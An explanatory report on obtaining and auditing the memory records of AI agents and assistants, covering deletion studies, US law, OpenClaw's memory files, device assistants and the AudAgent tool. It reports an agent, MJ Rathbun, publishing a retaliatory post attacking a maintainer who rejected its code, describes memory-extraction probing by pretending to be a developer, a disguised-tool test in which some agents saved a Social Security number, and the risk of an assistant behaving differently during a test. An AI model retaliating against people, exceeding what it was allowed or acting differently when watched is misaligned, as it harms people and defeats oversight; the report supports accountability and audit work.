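In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They planted three invented codes in each of 50 long chat histories and stored the histories in their own memory system. They then tried to make the assistant reveal the codes by asking directly, asking what it remembered about the user, and pretending to be a developer who needed a debugging dump. They repeated the questions after deleting the codes in different ways.

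When the system stored only raw text, deleting that text cut the recovery rate from 79% to zero with Google's Gemma 3 12B model. When the system instead stored key facts that a model had extracted, the rate was 21% both before and after the researchers deleted the raw text. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the rate after deletion was similar, at 22%.

Summarising had therefore removed most of the codes, but deleting the source did not remove those left in the summaries. Three remedies each reduced recovery to zero: rewriting the summaries from the cleaned conversation, removing the code from every record, and replacing it everywhere with a redaction mark.

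These zeros cover only exact copies of the codes. Chen and colleagues did not look for paraphrases, and they left embeddings and cached copies for later work. The clinic's rule is easier to paraphrase than a random code, so a search for its original wording could miss a surviving paraphrase. The 21% is also a poor estimate for any commercial service, because the study used 50 histories and a purpose-built system.

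Ameur and colleagues assumed a stronger investigator, with every file and all current encryption keys. They planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and had a seven-billion-parameter model write the memory. After ordinary deletion, the investigator recovered 70 of the secrets. When each record was encrypted separately and the deleted record's key was destroyed, 67 were still recoverable, because the model's copies had their own keys, which still existed.

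Linera makes the encryption key of each memory depend on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that memory. Destroying a source's key makes every memory written from that source unreadable, even in old backups. The investigator recovered none of the 71 secrets.

This protection also erases memories that merely shared a context with the deleted message. If a customer deletes a random share p of its messages, a memory written from f messages survives with probability of about

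(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are deleted, a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one written from 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of memories when the model read four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it read whole sessions and earlier summaries. A service that used this method could honestly tell an auditor that it cannot recover a deleted fact, and one patient's deletion request might destroy evidence about many other patients.

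Even if a service deletes a message and every copy of it, the remaining records may be enough to work out what the message said. For *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built long conversations containing 456 secrets, each stated outright in some messages and also inferable from a combination of ordinary ones. They deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from them. A model given the surviving evidence directly still worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the system.

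The assistant's answers made deletion look much more effective than it was. In one system that retrieved whole sessions, the assistant answered correctly for 17.3% of secrets after deletion, but the surviving records contained enough information to answer for 98.7%. An auditor should therefore not accept an assistant's failure to recall something as proof that the service has deleted it. An auditor trying to recover evidence should also ask for the whole store rather than rely on the service's search. At the clinic, a summer of replies without the review line would reveal the rule even if the service had deleted the rule itself.

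### The order of requests

The auditor should normally start with the service's customer, here the clinic, which has the account key, knows which users and agents matter, and can tell the service to cooperate. The auditor should send the request before anyone tidies the account, since a well-meaning receptionist might delete the faulty rule and make it harder to trace.

The auditor next asks the service for what the customer cannot export: backups, access logs, internal search settings and records of background changes. If the clinic might destroy evidence, the auditor should ask an authority with legal powers to contact the service first.

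The cloud company that rents computers to the service is the last resort. It may have disk copies and network logs, but the service may have encrypted the disks, and the cloud company won't know which records belong to the clinic. Its customer is the memory service, so the clinic's permission alone may not be enough for it to release the records.

Before writing to the service, the auditor should read its terms and its data-processing agreement, the contract that governs how it handles personal data for the customer. The relevant clauses cover demands from outsiders, notice to the customer, subcontractors and deletion when the contract ends. Where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies and the service acts as the clinic's processor, this agreement must limit the service to the clinic's documented instructions and allow audits by the clinic or an auditor it appoints. An outside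 auditor can therefore gain the right to inspect the service by being appointed by the clinic.

### The Stored Communications Act

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies that carry or store electronic communications for the public may disclose the contents. It distinguishes electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, from remote computing services, which offer the public storage or processing.

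A hosted memory service looks more like a remote computing service. The Act's protection for such services includes material that a computer creates by processing the customer's communications, which seems to describe extracted facts well. The Act defines contents to include information about the meaning of a communication, but no court appears to have decided whether that covers an embedding.

The Act's bar on disclosure may not cover some memory services, because it applies only if the provider holds the material solely to store or process it for the customer and has no permission to access the contents for other purposes. If a service's terms let it use customers' memories to improve its own products, an auditor could argue that the Act does not bar disclosure. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta in *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), but the state's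 Supreme Court then agreed to review the decision, so an auditor should check the outcome before relying on the case. The argument also appears to be untested for memory services.

The subscriber to a remote computing service can consent to disclosure, and here that would be the clinic, as the account holder. The sender or intended recipient of a communication can also consent, but it is unclear whether a patient counts as the sender when the receptionist pastes the patient's message into the assistant. The clinic's written consent avoids that question.

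Consent allows the service to disclose contents but does not by itself require it to. Courts have generally refused to let parties in civil cases subpoena contents from a provider. But a court can order the clinic to produce data under its control, and the clinic can then export the data itself. Government investigators can compel the service to disclose contents, usually with a search warrant.

Access logs are easier to obtain because the Act lets a provider give records about a customer, as opposed to the contents of communications, to anyone outside government. A log of times, account names and record numbers probably qualifies, though one that includes the text of searches probably does not. Privacy law or the service's contract may still forbid disclosure.

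The Act also lets a government body, but no one else, require a provider to preserve records. The provider must then keep the records it already has for 90 days, and a renewed request adds another 90. The request doesn't cover records created later, and the provider doesn't have to hand anything over until it receives a court order or other legal process.

That suits an email account better than a memory store whose software keeps changing its contents. To preserve the clinic's rule as it stood on the day of the request, the service would have to make a snapshot or stop its background software. No court appears to have ruled on whether the Act requires either step. A private auditor cannot use this power, and should have the clinic instruct the service to make a snapshot immediately.

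### A specimen request

The clinic could send the service the following request, with the auditor named as the recipient.

> We consent to the disclosure of our account's data to the auditor named above. Please do the following.
>
> 1. Make a snapshot of our account today. Keep it, all existing backups and all deletion records until we write again. Suspend expiry and background changes, or tell us which ones you cannot suspend.
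> 2. Supply every record for every user, agent and session, including records marked as invalid, expired or deleted. Do not merge records or resolve conflicts between them.
> 3. For each record, give its identifier, full text, all dates, source messages, and the person or program that created and last changed it.
> 4. Supply the history of changes since 1 March, the original conversations and every summary derived from them.
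> 5. Supply the embeddings, the name and version of the embedding model, and the search settings, with the date of each change.
> 6. State which version of your extraction software and which language model processed our messages, and when either changed.
> 7. Supply logs of all reads and writes, including which records each search returned.
> 8. Name every subcontractor that stores or processes our data.
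> 9. Give the number of records of each type. For anything missing, state whether you deleted it, never recorded it or are withholding it.

Several signs suggest that the answer is incomplete:

- The number of records differs from the total in the service's own list, or all the records belong to one user.
- The export ran while the service was still processing it. Mem0 warns that a download at that stage returns incomplete data.
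- Months of use have produced no conflicting facts. The export may have kept only the newest version of each.
- Facts refer to source messages that are missing, or a fact has an end date but nothing explains why.
- A Letta agent file arrives without its archive, or a git repository arrives with only its latest version.

The auditor can check the export independently by drawing a sample of remembered facts from the model developer's logs and looking for each one in the export. If a share q of the store is missing at random, the chance that all n sampled facts are present is (1 − q)^n. With 5% missing and a sample of 60, that chance is about 4.6%, so the auditor would probably notice the loss. The check is weaker for rarely used facts, and the auditor must allow for legitimate deletions since the call. But if the rule about the review line appears in the logs for June and the service's records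 contain no trace of it, the auditor can ask the service to explain that specific gap.

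## Obtaining records from agents that people run themselves

Suppose the clinic's assistant runs on OpenClaw with its standard memory, and the clinic pays no memory service. The rule about the review line is in a text file on the front-desk laptop. No memory company has an account to search, so the auditor has to ask the clinic. A cooperative operator can supply nearly everything in an afternoon, but any operator can delete everything in minutes, as the operator of an agent called MJ Rathbun reportedly did in February 2026.

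### OpenClaw's memory files

OpenClaw keeps its memory as plain text in a folder called the workspace. Four kinds of file matter most:

- SOUL.md sets the agent's character, values and limits. The default version invites the agent to update the file itself.
- USER.md holds preferences and facts about the user, written as instructions. Each should carry the date the agent observed it and a mark for whether it still applies.
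- MEMORY.md holds other lasting facts and decisions.
- Dated notes, at least one file for each day the agent records something, hold observations and summaries of sessions.

The model receives SOUL.md, USER.md and MEMORY.md at the start of a session, and the notes from today and yesterday when the user opens a new session. It receives older notes only if it searches for them. The clinic receptionist's instruction would probably go into that day's note, where two automatic processes could affect what happens to it.

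When a conversation grows too long for the model's input, OpenClaw compresses it into a summary. Just before doing so, it runs an extra turn, hidden from the user, that prompts the model to save anything important. This is on by default, so the files can contain notes that nobody asked the agent to save. The operator can assign this turn to a different model, so the model that wrote a note may not be the one that wrote the replies.

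The other process, which OpenClaw calls dreaming, is a scheduled job that moves material from the dated notes into MEMORY.md. It is also on by default. The software scores each candidate and checks how often the agent has recalled it and how varied the searches that found it were. A model then decides which qualifying items to merge and which older entries to replace. Text from untrusted sources doesn't qualify. The software writes a summary of each run, including the number of rewrites, to DREAMS.md for people to review.

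The clinic's note would be a strong candidate for MEMORY.md because patients often ask for repeat prescriptions, in different words, and the agent would keep finding it. Once the rule was there, the model would receive it in every session, and a merge could drop the detail that the receptionist meant one patient. OpenClaw advises that a note about an approval should include when the approval applies, when it expires and who gave it, but the software doesn't enforce this.

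The auditor needs the session transcript to find out what the receptionist meant. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed an early-February version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each action and compared successive images. They found that transcripts were the richest record on the machine, containing the messages, each tool call with its result, and whatever reasoning the model's provider returned. Deleting a session only renamed its transcript file.

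Transcripts can also reveal old versions of the memory files. When the agent edits a file with its tools, the transcript records the text it wrote, and when it opens a file, the transcript records the contents. A change made in a text editor leaves no such entry. If a new line appears the second time the agent reads a file, and the transcript records no edit in between, a person or another program probably added it.

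### Memory imported from other products

OpenClaw can import memory from Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), Claude Code and the agent framework Hermes. It copies only the memory files and puts each product's files in a separate folder. The new agent can search these files, but OpenClaw doesn't merge them into MEMORY.md.

One workspace can therefore contain notes that OpenAI's models wrote in Codex and notes that Claude wrote in Claude Code, and a third developer's model may now be reading both. A note such as "don't ask before running this" may be harmless in an agent that tests code but could do damage in one that sends email. None of the developers would have seen the note in both settings. The notes are also free-form text, the format that Goyal and Ray found sensitive to a change of model.

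The folder name shows which product a note came from, but not which model version wrote it. The import also leaves out the sessions that led to the note. OpenClaw leaves the source files unchanged, so the auditor should ask for the Codex, Claude Code and Hermes folders as well. If the operator replaced an earlier import, OpenClaw first made a backup, which may contain notes that are no longer in the workspace.

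### What OpenClaw's maintainers control

OpenClaw's maintainers normally hold none of the clinic's memory, because the software runs on the clinic's machine. But they can give an auditor the source code and default files for any version, and explain log formats that have since changed. The default SOUL.md is especially useful, because comparing it with the operator's copy shows which lines came with the software and which were added later.

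Their design choices also determine what evidence exists. They turned dreaming on by default. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert examined, the code deleted runtime logs after 24 hours, and operators had no setting to keep them longer. Any legal duty on framework makers would probably concern choices like these.

Backups have become a larger part of the product. The summary of OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, the October 2026 release, names full backups as a main feature, and the project also advertises versioned state. OpenClaw's *Backups*, a guide for operators, describes two tools that an auditor should distinguish:

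- A full archive contains the databases, settings, credentials and, unless the operator excludes them, the workspaces.
- A Git backup keeps a history of the databases, with a new version each time their contents change.

SOUL.md is a workspace file, so a Git backup of the databases doesn't include it. If a person edits SOUL.md by hand, the auditor can date the change only by comparing full archives made before and after it, or from another copy of the file. OpenClaw can make daily archives, but the operator has to turn them on.

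### The MJ Rathbun case

The main account of this case is Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he rejected a code change from an agent that used the name MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib required a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had reserved this task for beginners.

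On 11 February, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. It then linked to the post in a comment on the rejected change, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced that comment. The agent later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

Nobody knew who ran the agent. Shambaugh collected its public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. The 59 hours of activity are good evidence that software was doing the work, but they don't show whether a person had told the agent to retaliate.

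Shambaugh publicly asked the operator for the history of SOUL.md and proposed a way to check any reply. The operator would send a unique key in a private message, then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. An auditor could use this method with any anonymous operator. It shows that the person controls the account, but not that the files they send are genuine.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh reports that the operator described an OpenClaw agent on an isolated virtual machine, and said they had switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything. They denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. Their usual messages were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

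The operator also published SOUL.md, which called the agent a "scientific programming God" and contained the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator could not say when either heading was added or changed. The agent posted its own copy, which matched except that the last several lines were missing.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an agent. If the agent had acted without instruction, Shambaugh could not tell how much the operator and the agent had each contributed to the combative lines. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI, likewise concludes that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack.

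The transcripts could have narrowed this down much further, because they would have shown the operator's messages before the post and any edit the agent made to SOUL.md with its tools. They might still not have explained the model's choice. Gruber and Hilgert note that providers of leading models return only summaries of the model's reasoning, and that the summaries can omit what influenced an answer.

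By 21 February it was too late to obtain the agent's records. According to a notice on the agent's GitHub profile, quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator had deleted the virtual machine and the rented server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable".

#### What each party could have supplied

The table applies when the agent ran a version like the one Gruber and Hilgert examined and the providers kept logs for the usual 30 days.

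| Date | Operator | Model providers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February: attack published | Transcripts, all memory files, settings and runtime logs | Input and output of each call they served | Posts, comments and code with times; account records |
| 12–13 February: agent still in its 59-hour run | The same, but a restart could delete runtime logs from the 11th | The same, with newer calls | The same, with newer activity |
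| 14–16 February: operator still unknown | The same, but nobody knew whom to ask | The same, if anyone could identify the account | The same |
| About 17 February: operator comes forward | The same, now by direct request | The operator could name the accounts and consent to disclosure | The same |
| By 21 February: machine deleted | Only copies saved elsewhere | The same | The public record, which Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep |
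| After about 13 March | Only copies saved elsewhere | Calls from the 11th probably deleted, unless a provider had flagged or preserved them | The public record |

OpenClaw's maintainers could have supplied the default SOUL.md on any of these dates. If the operator rented the server from a hosting company, that company may also have had payment records and, for a time, a backup of the disk.

The providers' logs may have been the best way to date the disputed lines. OpenClaw puts SOUL.md into the model's input, so each logged call would contain the file as it was then. Switching providers split the record of what the agent did, but each provider would still have received copies of SOUL.md. If one logged call lacked "Don't stand down" and the next contained it, the change happened between the two. Shambaugh wrote that week that OpenClaw had been released only about two weeks earlier, so 30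 days of logs could have covered most of the time the agent had been running.

Before the operator came forward, someone would have had to find the account, perhaps with the marker search that Chocron and colleagues propose. Asking the operator for the records might then have been enough, but there is no public sign that anyone did.

Unless somebody kept a private copy, the lost material includes the operator's messages, the agent's dated notes, its tool calls outside GitHub and the edit history of SOUL.md. The published SOUL.md survives, but outsiders have nothing to check it against.

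### Capturing a self-run agent

A cooperative operator should start collecting records before changing anything or asking the agent what happened, because the agent may save that conversation as a new memory or edit an old one.

1. Copy the runtime logs. In the early-February version they were in a temporary folder, and the software deleted old ones when it started up. Many Linux systems also empty that folder when the machine restarts.
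2. Stop writes. Shut down the Gateway, OpenClaw's background program, through whatever service starts it, so that it doesn't restart by itself. This also stops dreaming and other scheduled jobs. Note the time.
3. Copy the workspace and databases. On a virtual machine, take an image of the whole disk. Otherwise, copy the .openclaw folder and any agent folders or workspaces stored elsewhere. Then make a full archive with OpenClaw's own command and its verification option.
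4. Hash the copies. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Send the hashes to the auditor the same day.
5. Record versions. List the versions of OpenClaw and each plugin, every model and provider the agent used, and the embedding model.
6. Export the session logs in a readable form. Include sessions marked as deleted, sessions of any helper agents and the run history of scheduled jobs.
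7. Replace all passwords and access keys. The archive contains the old ones, and the auditor has no need for working keys.

The disk copy may preserve the remains of deleted entries, while the archive is easier to check and restore. OpenClaw removes those remains from the archive by compacting its databases as it archives them. According to *Backup*, OpenClaw's reference page for the command, the software can make an archive while the agent is running, but the settings and databases may then come from slightly different times. Stopping the Gateway first avoids this.

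Hashes show that nobody has changed the copies since the operator calculated them, but they don't rule out earlier edits by the operator. The auditor can look for such edits by comparing the transcripts with records the operator doesn't control, such as GitHub's timestamps or a provider's logs. Gruber and Hilgert add a check within the machine, where a tool call that appears in the runtime logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript.

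#### Common failures

Several problems can leave a capture incomplete or misleading:

- The model saw less than the file contains. If MEMORY.md exceeds its size limit, OpenClaw keeps the whole file on disk but shortens the copy it gives the model. A rule near the end may have had no effect. OpenClaw has a command that compares the two sizes, and the operator should save its output.
- The runtime logs are gone. The auditor can still use the transcripts, but loses a way to check them and some evidence of which tools the agent had.
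- Memory is on someone else's computer. An operator can replace the built-in memory with a plugin such as Honcho, and if the plugin uses a hosted service, the auditor has to approach that service too. Even the built-in search uses OpenAI's embedding models by default so, as with Mem0, OpenAI may have received the text of notes.
- The archive leaves out the workspace. One option excludes it, and another saves only the main settings file. Neither archive would contain SOUL.md.
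- The database copy is unusable. Copying a live database file by hand can corrupt the copy. Some installations also keep their data in PostgreSQL, a separate database program, with only a small pointer file in the folder.
- The auditor mistakes the agent for a person. When an agent gives a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instruction as a user message. Before concluding that the operator ordered something, the auditor should check whether another session started this one.
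- The auditor reports a loss that didn't happen. OpenClaw rearranges folders inside an archive, so a search for the usual agent path finds nothing even when the databases are there. The archive's manifest lists what it contains.

Even a perfect capture doesn't include the exact input to each past call, because OpenClaw doesn't store it. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert examined, the report of which files the software had inserted was sometimes missing and sometimes covered only the latest call. The auditor has to work out the rest from the transcripts, file dates and any logs the provider still has.

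### Designing agents to leave better records

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can be held accountable for an agent's actions unless the system produces enough trustworthy evidence. It sets five conditions for a sound audit, and the MJ Rathbun case fails to meet most of them.

| Condition | Question for the auditor | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Public posts and code survive; private tool calls don't |
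| Lifecycle coverage | What attempts, retries and approvals surrounded the action? | Lost with the transcripts |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the agent broke a rule? | No record shows whether a person approved the post |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused the action? | The account is known, but not the operator's name or who wrote the disputed lines |
| Evidence integrity | Could someone have altered the record? | Nobody can verify the published SOUL.md |

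On the third condition, Nian and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot determine from a record whether an agent broke a rule if none of the relevant entries contain a piece of information the rule depends on. This holds however many other events the record includes. An operator who wants to show that a person approved each public post therefore has to record approvals from the start.

An automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which did not include OpenClaw, produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Weak security makes records less trustworthy, but these findings don't directly measure missing records.

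Tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs, suggest that better records need not slow an agent down much. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It also signs its records and links each to the one before, so that later changes can be detected. If a rule had required a person to approve public posts, such a program could have recorded whether MJ Rathbun's operator approved them. But the operator could have deleted that record along with the machine, so a copy would have to be kept elsewhere.

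The third concerns cases where the ordinary logs are missing. Nian and colleagues slightly shift a model's word choices according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with the keys can then estimate which agent wrote each part of a document. In tests with four to six agents working together, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce) to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, it identified the right agent 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

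This method recovers authorship and the order of the passages, but not the tool calls or the messages between agents. It can't show whether an agent broke a rule, and it can't repair an altered record. Someone also has to add the pattern while the model is writing, and an operator who rents a commercial model usually can't do that without the provider's help. The method would therefore not have recovered the edit history of MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md.

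## Obtaining records from phones and personal computers

Suppose one of the clinic's doctors drafts replies to patients with the assistant built into a phone's operating system. The assistant can draw on the doctor's messages, contacts and calendar. If it starts leaving out the review line, no memory service has a record of why, and the doctor can't copy a folder, as the operator of an OpenClaw agent can. The phone's maker wrote the assistant but may be unable to read the data stored by it.

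Built-in personalization works much like the clinic's own assistant, except that it retrieves material from the user's apps. The adapted state may therefore be an index of ordinary personal data, with no entry that resembles a learned rule. A dozen old messages in which the doctor happened to omit the review line could have the same effect as the memory service's note. A small model on the device answers simple requests, and a larger one on a server answers the rest.

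Encryption limits what a holder can supply. With end-to-end encryption, only the user's devices have the keys, so a company can store a full copy of the data without being able to read it.

### What Apple, Google and Microsoft store

#### Apple

Apple released its new assistant, Siri AI, in beta on 14 September (iClarified, *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context*, 2026). *iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026) describes Siri AI's personal context as a built-in knowledge graph about the user. Apple may also be working on a more explicit memory. *Apple Developing Siri AI 'Memory Graph' for Personal Context* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Apple's code points to an unfinished system covering relationships, routines and health. An auditor examining such a system might find conclusions about the phone's owner as well as the owner's data.

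When a request is too demanding for the phone, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), servers that run Apple's larger models. In its privacy notice of 14 September, Apple says PCC doesn't keep the request or the reply, and Apple can't read them. Apple may record their approximate size, the feature involved and the time taken, but doesn't link these to an account. An auditor therefore can't search Apple's PCC logs for fragments of memory, as they could with an ordinary inference provider's logs.

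A different rule applied to older Siri requests. Under Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a notice from February, Apple could keep transcripts for up to two years with a random identifier that changed several times an hour. Apple could read a transcript but couldn't search for it by the doctor's name. Users who join the scheme described in Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* also let Apple store audio recordings. An auditor should ask Apple which rules applied on the date in question.

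#### Google

Google divides personalization between the phone and the user's Google account. On many Android phones, a small model, Gemini Nano, runs inside AICore, a system service that Google designed to keep no record of a request after answering it. Magic Cue, which Google launched on its Pixel phones in 2025, suggests details from the user's email, messages and calendar. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a protected cloud service for harder requests. Google says it can't read the service's contents.

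The Gemini app normally stores its chat history in the user's account, where Google controls the keys. Google can therefore supply the contents of those chats itself, much as a hosted memory service can.

Auditors may struggle to work out which arrangement covers a particular feature. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined what phone assistants can read from secure chat apps and found that poor documentation left some practices unclear.

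#### Microsoft

Recall regularly takes screenshots that the user can search. It runs on Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers built to run AI models. PC Gamer's *Windows Recall gets an export feature* describes the store as an encrypted database on the PC. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft Copilot Recall* reports that Microsoft withdrew an early version that stored data unencrypted. Recall now runs only if the user turns it on.

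According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), Recall encrypts its snapshots, and the PC's security chip protects the keys. Recall processes the snapshots in an isolated area of memory, and the user unlocks them by signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN through Windows Hello. A disk image, which is very useful for auditing OpenClaw, would therefore give an auditor only encrypted snapshots.

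Recall's screenshots may also provide evidence about other AI systems. If the clinic's receptionist had Recall running in spring, it may have captured the instruction about the review line. That screenshot could still exist months after the model developer's logs expired.

#### Comparison

The retention periods in the table come from Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* for Siri and EMARKETER's *Siri’s privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage* for Gemini.

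| | Siri AI | Gemini on Android | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Chats; index of personal data | Chats in the account; personal data on the phone | Screenshots, with times and details of open apps |
| Keys | On the user's devices | With Google for the account; on the phone for local data | In the PC's security chip |
| Sync | Chats, through end-to-end encrypted iCloud | Chats, through the account | None |
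| Duration of storage | Chats: 30 days, one year or forever | Chats: automatic deletion after 3, 18 or 36 months, if the user chooses it | Until the user deletes them or they reach a storage limit |
| Inspection and export | The user can read chats and export a log of cloud requests; Apple documents no export of the index | The user can read and download account history; local features vary | The user can search everything, but export is only for the European Economic Area |

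Apple's exportable log is called the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report. The user has to turn on logging and choose how long a period it covers. The log lists requests that left the device, including any sent to outside services through extensions, so an auditor shouldn't expect it to cover work by on-device models. Apple warns that the report may also miss recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled.

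### Recall export as access by consent

Microsoft's *Export Recall snapshots* describes how users in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, can export their snapshots. If the clinic were in the EEA and the doctor used Recall on a laptop, the process would be as follows.

1. During Recall's setup, Windows shows the doctor a 32-character export code, once. Microsoft has no copy.
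2. If the clinic manages the laptop, its administrator must allow exports. *Allow export of Recall and snapshot information*, the text of the Windows setting for this, explains that exports are otherwise off. The administrator can't start one on the doctor's behalf.
3. The doctor chooses the past seven days, the past 30 days or everything, and confirms through Windows Hello. The doctor can also start a continuous export of new snapshots, with a reminder every 30 days that it is on.
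4. The doctor gives the auditor the exported folder and the code.
5. The auditor's software decrypts each snapshot into an image and a small text file of details such as the date and time.

A doctor who has lost the code can get a new one only by resetting Recall, which deletes every stored snapshot. The doctor can still search Recall on the laptop, so the auditor should sit beside the doctor and look at the relevant snapshots there.

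Sharing the code also gives the auditor more access than a single export requires. Microsoft's *Decrypt exported snapshots from Recall* shows that the software calculates one key from the code and uses it to unlock a separate key inside each snapshot file. The same code therefore opens all the doctor's exports until the next reset. It would be safer to decrypt the files on the doctor's laptop and give the auditor only the relevant images. Many of these images could show patients' records, and the doctor's consent does not replace consent from the patients.

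Successful decryption doesn't prove that the set is complete or genuine. The doctor could delete snapshots before the export or remove files afterwards. The PC doesn't sign the files, so anyone with the code could encrypt an altered image that would decrypt normally. An auditor should compare the images with records the doctor doesn't control, such as the memory service's logs.

The export also lacks the search index, so an auditor can see what was on the screen but can't rerun Recall's searches as they worked on the laptop.

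Microsoft's guide for developers limits the export to preview versions of Windows, but the guide is probably out of date on this point, since Microsoft's support page has no such condition and ITdaily's *Windows Recall available for European users* reported Recall's general release in Europe. The product may soon change, since *Windows 11* (2026), a German news report from November, says Microsoft plans to alter Recall and then extend it to more users. Microsoft is also testing an app called Project Pantheon. According to *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026), the app saves only what the user selects. That is better for privacy, but an auditor would find only what the user chose to save.

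### Three requests

An auditor can ask the maker for its code and retention rules, ask the user for the stored contents, or ask the maker for a tool that tests the assistant on the device and returns only the results.

#### Code and retention rules from the maker

The code and rules show what the software can store, where the keys are and when it deletes data. They can also show how the assistant chooses which personal data to give the model, but not what is on the doctor's phone.

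Apple already publishes some of this for its servers. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that PCC would also run on Google's cloud, with Apple still controlling the software. Apple promised to publish all the programs that run there and to give security researchers access to working servers in a research mode. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* pointed out that until this inspection begins, people largely have to take Apple's word that the new arrangement is secure. An auditor should therefore establish which parts outsiders have examined. Even a full inspection of PCC would not cover the phone software that selects the personal data.

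#### Contents from the user

Unless a court compels disclosure, the auditor needs the user's consent to see what is on the device. The contents can show that a particular message or chat was there when the user shared it, but not that the assistant used it. The user may also be unable to export the index used to select material for the assistant.

The user's account of what happened may also be wrong. *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026) explains that turning on the new Siri merges it with Spotlight, the iPhone's search function. The doctor may think of a request as an ordinary search and tell the auditor in good faith that Siri wasn't involved.

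#### Test results from the device

Apple, Google and Microsoft don't appear to offer outside auditors a tool of the third kind. Such a tool could give the doctor's assistant 40 invented messages from patients who want repeat prescriptions, run each message once with the doctor's personal data available and once without, and count the replies that include the review line. If 6 replies included it with the data and 38 without, the auditor would know that something in the data was suppressing the line. The auditor wouldn't know which item was responsible, but could then ask the doctor for only the messages about repeat prescriptions.

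The tool would have to stop the assistant from saving the test messages as new memories or sending the replies to anyone. It would also need to limit the questions. An auditor who could ask any yes-or-no question could distinguish about a million possibilities with 20 answers (2^20 = 1,048,576), which is enough to extract private facts without seeing a message. The user should be able to read the questions and the results before the phone sends anything.

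Because the maker would be writing a test of its own product, independent researchers would have to check that the tool reports honestly and that the assistant doesn't behave differently during a test. To make cheating harder, the auditor should choose the test messages after the maker has finalized the tool's code.

The doctor could try a rough version by hand, asking the assistant the same question before and after cutting off its access to messages. With only a few attempts, the doctor could easily mistake ordinary variation between replies for an effect of the cutoff.

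### AudAgent

*AudAgent* (2026), by Zheng, Chen and Hu, presents a tool that lets users check whether an agent follows its privacy policy when handling their data. The tool runs on the user's own machine and works with agents that users run themselves, provided it can read the agents' traffic.

The process begins with the policy. Four language models each turn it into a list of data types with rules for collecting, using, sharing and keeping them. AudAgent retains the data types that at least three of the models found. Suppose each of M models judges an item correctly with probability α, independently of the others, and the item is equally likely to belong in the list or not. If m models include it, the probability that it belongs is

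1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α)^(2m − M))

If four models are each right 80% of the time and three of them agree, their shared answer would be right 94% of the time if their mistakes were independent. The real figure is probably lower because language models share training data and so tend to make the same mistakes.

While the agent works, AudAgent reads the traffic between the agent, its model and its tools. It uses Presidio, an open-source program from Microsoft, to look for personal data such as email addresses, then checks each item against the rules and can block the action. In one test, a user set a rule against sharing personal email addresses, then asked an agent running on Claude to find more contact details for a friend, Bob. AudAgent detected the agent sending Bob's email address to a search tool.

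The researchers also asked agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to search the web for an invented US Social Security number. All four refused. The researchers then disguised the search tool as one that saves notes and asked each agent to save the number. GPT-4o refused, DeepSeek warned the user and asked for confirmation, and Claude and Gemini went ahead. When given a rule against sharing such numbers, AudAgent blocked all four agents.

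This is weaker evidence about the models than it may seem. Saving one's own number in one's own notes is a reasonable request, nothing in the tool's description indicated the danger, and all four models are now old. The result does show why checking the actual traffic is useful, since that check works even when a tool's description is false.

AudAgent's detector found 75% of the personal data in 100 test prompts, and 86% of its detections were correct. On 100 samples from a harder set, it found 52%, and 64% of its detections were correct. Zheng and colleagues prove that a run that passes the check has broken no rule, but only if the detector finds every sensitive item. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of compliance, though a warning is still worth following up.

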